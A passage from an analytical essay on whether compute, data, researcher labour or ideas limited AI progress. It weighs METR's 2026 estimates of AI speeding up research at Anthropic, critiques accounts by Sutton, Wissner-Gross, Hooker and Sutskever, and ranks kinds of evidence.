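Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, which supports the first version. But the compute used for the more demanding ones grew about as fast as that used for the largest training runs, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate grew 2.3-fold a year. This supports the second version, since it would be expected if experiments had to keep up with the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some methods show their full benefit only at scale, which supports the second version too.

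The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was several times its compute for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. The second version is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that every company could always run the same number of full-size experiments. The estimate then depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

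### A large increase in research labour

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the researchers' work, which allows a rough test. If people had been the main limit, a large increase in research labour should have sped up progress greatly.

Experimental evidence indicates that better AI speeds up some research work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a single, well-defined task, so the result does not show how much faster a whole research programme would go.

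METR also studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

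METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

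Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% leaves out an input. METR ruled out compute for training, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI allowed them to produce more ideas, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

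labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company quadruples its research compute to match, progress speeds up fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half.

The reply holds only if Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to labour. A company must buy extra chips for experiments or take them from training and customers, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. If each doubling of research compute doubled the cost of the next unit, a company that valued every unit of progress equally would expand compute only about 1.3-fold for each doubling of labour. AI's share would then be about 62%.

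Tadepalli and METR may also be answering slightly different questions. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase, even though the researchers needed the compute to achieve it. Either way, the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are assumptions rather than measurements.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much extra labour doubling the overall pace would have required. Training compute contributes part of that pace, so if it kept growing as before, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour grows, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's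 staff informally reported that AI made them about twelve times as productive.

### What the test implies for earlier years

At face value, labour grew twelvefold while the pace of progress only doubled, which gives an average elasticity of about 0.28. If people had been the only limit, progress should have sped up far more. The increase in research compute that Tadepalli infers would lower the figure further, since labour would then account for only part of the speedup. But staff may have exaggerated how much AI helped them, which would make the true elasticity higher.

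The result also can't be applied directly to 2012. If labour and experiments are complements, the first extra researchers add more than later ones, who have less computing time available to them. An elasticity averaged over a twelvefold increase could therefore greatly understate what a small university group would have gained from one more good student. AI may also have multiplied some kinds of work, such as programming, much more than the judgement needed to choose a promising idea.

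The case that researchers were the limit is fairly strong up to about 2017. Important experiments could run on a few graphics cards, and before 2012 few people were looking for ways to train deep networks. Another capable group could plausibly have found better starting weights or residual connections a year or more earlier. When methods were the limit in this period, the field often needed more people rather than more equipment.

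The hypothesis is weaker for the large language models that followed. A second team like GPT-3's could not have trained the model without chips, while more compute would have improved the models even with existing methods. Ideas still mattered, but testing them also took compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to correct the earlier advice on model size.

By 2024 OpenAI was spending billions of dollars a year on compute for research. Greenblatt's exponents imply that doubling its researchers' labour would have sped up software progress by 46%, and doubling their compute would have sped it up by 37%. The two inputs would therefore have had similar effects, and doubling both would have doubled the pace.

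## How reliable are the people who say which input was binding?

Four well-known accounts of progress in AI give four different causes: compute, data, how well ideas suit the available machines, and the lucky arrival of all the inputs together in 2012. Two of them also differ on why IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. According to one, it won because of its enormous search through possible moves, and according to the other, because of its collection of grandmaster games.

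### Sutton's case for compute

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, that this helps at first but then stops helping, and that general methods that can use more computation eventually perform better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical programs that did much more calculation outperformed programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

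Sutton compares general methods with hand-built knowledge. He doesn't ask whether compute or data limited the general methods more, and he mentions training sets only in passing, when discussing speech. Two of his four cases are board games, where a program can use compute to generate data by playing against itself. For speech and photographs, people had to transcribe the recordings and label the pictures. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the human knowledge that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image.

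He argues that his lesson holds ultimately because computation keeps getting cheaper. That is plausible over several decades, but it explains little of what happened after 2012, when the largest training runs grew far faster than Moore's law would have allowed. Laboratories chose to buy and connect more chips, partly because earlier results had impressed them.

Better methods also mattered in the older record, where *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Sutton's lesson is useful for choosing a research programme for the next 20 years, but a laboratory in 2015 could not have used it to decide whether to buy chips or photographs.

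### Six breakthroughs and the age of their datasets

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge essay by the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, argues that data was the limiting input. He listed six famous advances and worked out how old the main method and dataset were at the time of each.

| Advance | Method and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
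| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
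| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | A collection of over 50 games, 2 years |

The methods were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three, so Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor.

The dates don't support this very well, because he dated methods from their earliest ancestor and data from the latest version. GoogLeNet was a new design in 2014 and used dropout, which was two years old. Watson's documents were updated the year before it won, but Wikipedia had existed since 2001. If we date GoogLeNet's method from dropout and Watson's text from Wikipedia's launch, the average age becomes about 14 years for methods and 4 years for data. Changing only these two of the twelve entries lowers the ratio from nearly seven to about three and a half.

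Some entries aren't really datasets that researchers were waiting for. The Atari collection is a set of games that a program practises on, so the amount of experience it provides is limited by the compute available to play them. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result, so the short gap may only show that the company collected the data when it was ready to use them.

The table has no column for hardware. Research teams usually use fairly recent computers, so the average age of their machines would probably also be low. By the same reasoning, hardware would be a limiting factor too.

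Wissner-Gross also chose "the most publicized AI advances", which leaves out every dataset that led to nothing. According to Communications of the ACM, one university's machine-learning repository holds more than 600 datasets and Google's search tool indexes some 25 million, but few come into wide use. A fair test would start from a list of datasets and count how many led to a breakthrough within, say, five years.

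His six cases support a weaker claim, that a published method can go unused for a decade or more until something else arrives, but they can't show what that something was. In the ImageNet case, the older methods used the photographs in two contests and hardly improved.

### Ideas that suited the machines

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. The processors of the time also suited neural networks poorly, since they executed instructions one after another and spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989. Hooker thinks this mismatch largely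 explains why they succeeded only two decades later, when researchers began using graphics cards designed for video games.

Her account improves on Sutton's in one respect, because it doesn't treat compute as a single quantity. An operation on one chip may be worth far more to a given method than an operation on another. Her best example is the network that Google trained on 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, she writes, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards. (That group, led by Adam Coates, reported using three machines, so her count seems to cover only one of them. The saving was still enormous.)

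Hooker overstates the case when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors wasn't possible. Hinton's group did it in 2006 in about a week, and Google did it with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Ordinary processors made training slow and expensive. She also treats the methods as nearly complete by 1989, although better starting weights, rectifiers and dropout came into use much later. She says little about labelled data.

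She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for instance, are an alternative to convolutional networks that should cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that laboratories use for large training runs. Nobody knows whether they would have done well on chips designed for them. Developing such a chip would take a company two to three years and $30 million to $80 million.

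Luck only partly determines whether hardware suits an algorithm. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design, for example by writing algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which creates a market for it. By the 2020s, chip companies were designing products around neural networks, so it was no longer a coincidence that the chips suited them.

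### Li, Hinton and Huang

In the popular version of the story, as Understanding AI tells it, Li supplied the data, Hinton the neural networks, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang the chips, each despite widespread doubt. Li said in 2024 that three elements of modern AI "converged for the first time" in AlexNet.

Unlike the others, this account treats the three inputs as complements. If each was worth little without the other two, picking one as the cause makes no sense. But the account doesn't address which input was hardest to get, and it makes their coming together look more sudden than it was. The Lugano group had already trained convolutional networks on graphics cards with labelled images. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, count four computer vision contests that Jürgen Schmidhuber's institute, where the group was based, won with deep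 networks between May 2011 and September 2012. AlexNet differed in the scale of its data and its audience.

The three heroes also had less foresight than the story suggests. When Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006, Huang had scientific computing in mind, not neural networks. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009. Hinton asked Nvidia for a free card, telling the company that he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy them, and it refused. There were presumably other stubborn outsiders whose bets failed and whom nobody writes about.

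### How ImageNet became the test that counted

Historians and sociologists of science ask why researchers changed their minds, not why the networks worked. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a long dispute in which researchers used data to judge between competing approaches.

In the 2000s, supporters of the support vector machine routinely objected to neural networks by saying "It's not convex." A convex problem is like a valley with a single lowest point, so a program that keeps moving downhill is sure to reach the best answer. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one. Support vector machines also performed very well on the small datasets of the time. In 2007, after a leading conference had rejected their papers, the neural network researchers organised their own session nearby and bussed participants to it. Yann LeCun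 gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex functions. He argued that if experiments worked without a theoretical guarantee, the theory was at fault.

Cardon and colleagues argue that neural network researchers won by changing what counted as a good result. Web companies had huge, messy collections of data and cared more about accuracy on them than about theoretical guarantees. Larger research datasets then revealed an advantage of neural networks that smaller datasets had hidden.

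Dotan and Milli make a similar argument about ImageNet. Suppose method A does better with 20,000 photographs and method B does better with a million. The field's choice of main test then determines which method looks better. It also determines which input looks scarce, because more photographs help B much more than A. In their view, ImageNet moved the field towards deep learning and, at the same time, towards tests with plentiful data and compute. If the field had scored methods by accuracy per label or per unit of electricity, it might have found a different input binding.

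Results on an established test are good evidence that deep learning didn't win only because its supporters chose the test. Malik, the former sceptic, recalls in Communications of the ACM that researchers openly debated in 2012 whether AlexNet's success would carry over to other tasks. Within a year or two, a modified version, first trained on ImageNet, had set records on the much smaller PASCAL VOC, the field's established test for finding objects. The choice of test affected how fast opinion changed, but the networks were better at recognising things in photographs.

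### Ages of research and of scaling

In November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said a new age of research was beginning, "just with big computers". He also said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to prove them, whereas by 2025 there was enough compute to test most ideas, and there were more companies than ideas.

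His periods describe the mood of the field better than its inputs. Training compute grew extremely fast during his first age of research, and during his age of scaling, reinforcement learning for reasoning gave OpenAI a large gain with almost no improvement in pretraining. He is more convincing when he says that most laboratories pursued the same recipe after GPT-3 because scaling gave companies a low-risk way to invest.

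Sutskever argued that new ideas need little compute, noting that AlexNet used two graphics cards and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. These figures leave out failed attempts. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas has to find out which will still work at scale.

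Sutskever also had a stake in the answer, because a smaller company can compete if ideas are the scarce input. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total, while by Patel's figures a company like OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. His stake doesn't make him wrong, and he gave reasons, such as the share of his rivals' computing that goes to serving customers. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

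### Why informed people get it wrong

People judge the same evidence differently in hindsight. At the end of 2011, even Li had begun to doubt ImageNet, but a year later the same photographs looked like what deep learning had been missing. By then, Hinton's 2006 view that computers and datasets were finally good enough also looked premature.

Participants tend to remember their own contribution as the decisive one. *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of Cardon and colleagues' article, opens with a computer vision researcher's 2018 recollection of the 2012 contest. In this account, which omits dropout and rectifiers, Li asks LeCun whether the winning network is fundamentally different from his 1980s designs, and LeCun answers that it is exactly the same.

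The same witness correctly recalls the main fact, a lead of about ten points, but gets many details wrong. He says the best rival's error was 27.03%, but it was 26.2%, and that the network had 100 million parameters, but it had 60 million. He remembers "enormous machines", although Krizhevsky used two consumer graphics cards. A historian who relied on him would overestimate how much hardware the result needed.

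Researchers who believe in a method can also blame its failures on a missing input. Another passage in the interview describes how LeCun, before 2010, answered critics of his ten-layer network by saying there wasn't enough data. He turned out to have a point. But Dotan and Milli note that people committed to any approach defend it by blaming a shortage of data or compute. Until somebody supplies the missing input, outsiders can't tell whether that explanation is correct or just an excuse.

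Most ideas that fail on the available hardware are never published, so a history based on published work will make the successful methods look more inevitable than they were. Capsule networks were an exception, because they were published and other researchers could find out why they ran badly.

Secrecy also hides successes. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions on why people learn from so much less data than models do, but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them. If he is right that a better method exists, outsiders in 2025 could not account for it when judging whether data was the binding input. OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's compute figures also became public only in late 2026.

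The hardest problem is that the inputs grew together. LeCun's early work on postal codes used 9,298 images of digits, and ImageNet grew to 14 million photographs. Cardon and colleagues plot the growth of datasets beside that of networks, whose number of units doubled every 2.4 years. They argue that the larger datasets made sense only with faster machines.

If data and compute always grew together, the record can't show how much each contributed. Suppose that each time a field has ten times as much data and ten times as much compute, its best score rises by ten points. Data may be responsible for nine of those points and compute for one, or the reverse. Both explanations fit every year of the record perfectly, and another decade of joint growth would not change that. Only a case in which one input grew without the other can decide between them.

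After 2012, companies wrote free software for training neural networks and designed chips for them because the networks were already doing well. Some of the growth in compute was therefore a result of progress, so a simple correlation between the two exaggerates how much of the progress compute caused.

### Which evidence deserves more weight?

These errors affect some kinds of evidence much more than others. The table starts with the strongest kind of evidence about what limited a particular model.

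| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rerun | Training a copy of AlexNet on half the photographs | How much one input matters to one model | May not hold for larger models or other methods |
| Natural experiment | US export controls and DeepSeek | How a whole laboratory copes with a shortage | Other things change at the same time |
| Statistical decomposition | The 22,000-fold estimate for language models | Rough shares of past gains | Depends on the assumed formula |
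| Statement made at the time | OpenAI's staff on GPT-4.5 | What people believed they lacked before they knew the outcome | Speakers have interests and know only current methods |
| Recollection | The 2018 interview about AlexNet | Motives, doubts and events nobody wrote down | Details shift to fit the outcome |

Controlled reruns are the most reliable evidence because they separate the effects of inputs that grew together. They can still mislead, as Kaplan and colleagues' careful experiments on model size did. Reruns of old networks can show that a better result was possible with the machines of 1989 or 2015, but not how soon anyone would have thought of the method.

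A natural experiment is messier than a rerun, but it includes things that no rerun can, such as engineers finding ways around a shortage. The ImageNet contests of 2010 to 2012 were a useful natural experiment because the supply of photographs hardly changed.

Decomposition ranks third because a change of assumptions can alter the estimated gain several thousandfold. It also measures what changed, rather than which input was scarce. Its advantage is that it covers the large models that few researchers can afford to retrain.

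Statements made at the time are better evidence than memories because the speaker didn't yet know how things would turn out. They are most useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong, which happened to Villalobos and colleagues' first forecast of when high-quality text would run out. The AlexNet team was right that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would both help, but it didn't say which would help more.

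The order changes when the question is what limited the pace of research. Nobody has rerun a laboratory with twice the staff, and published results contain little about experiments that researchers never got to try. A natural experiment, such as the arrival of AI research assistants, is better evidence here than any retrained network. A research manager's complaint about the queue for machines, written the same week, may be the next best evidence.
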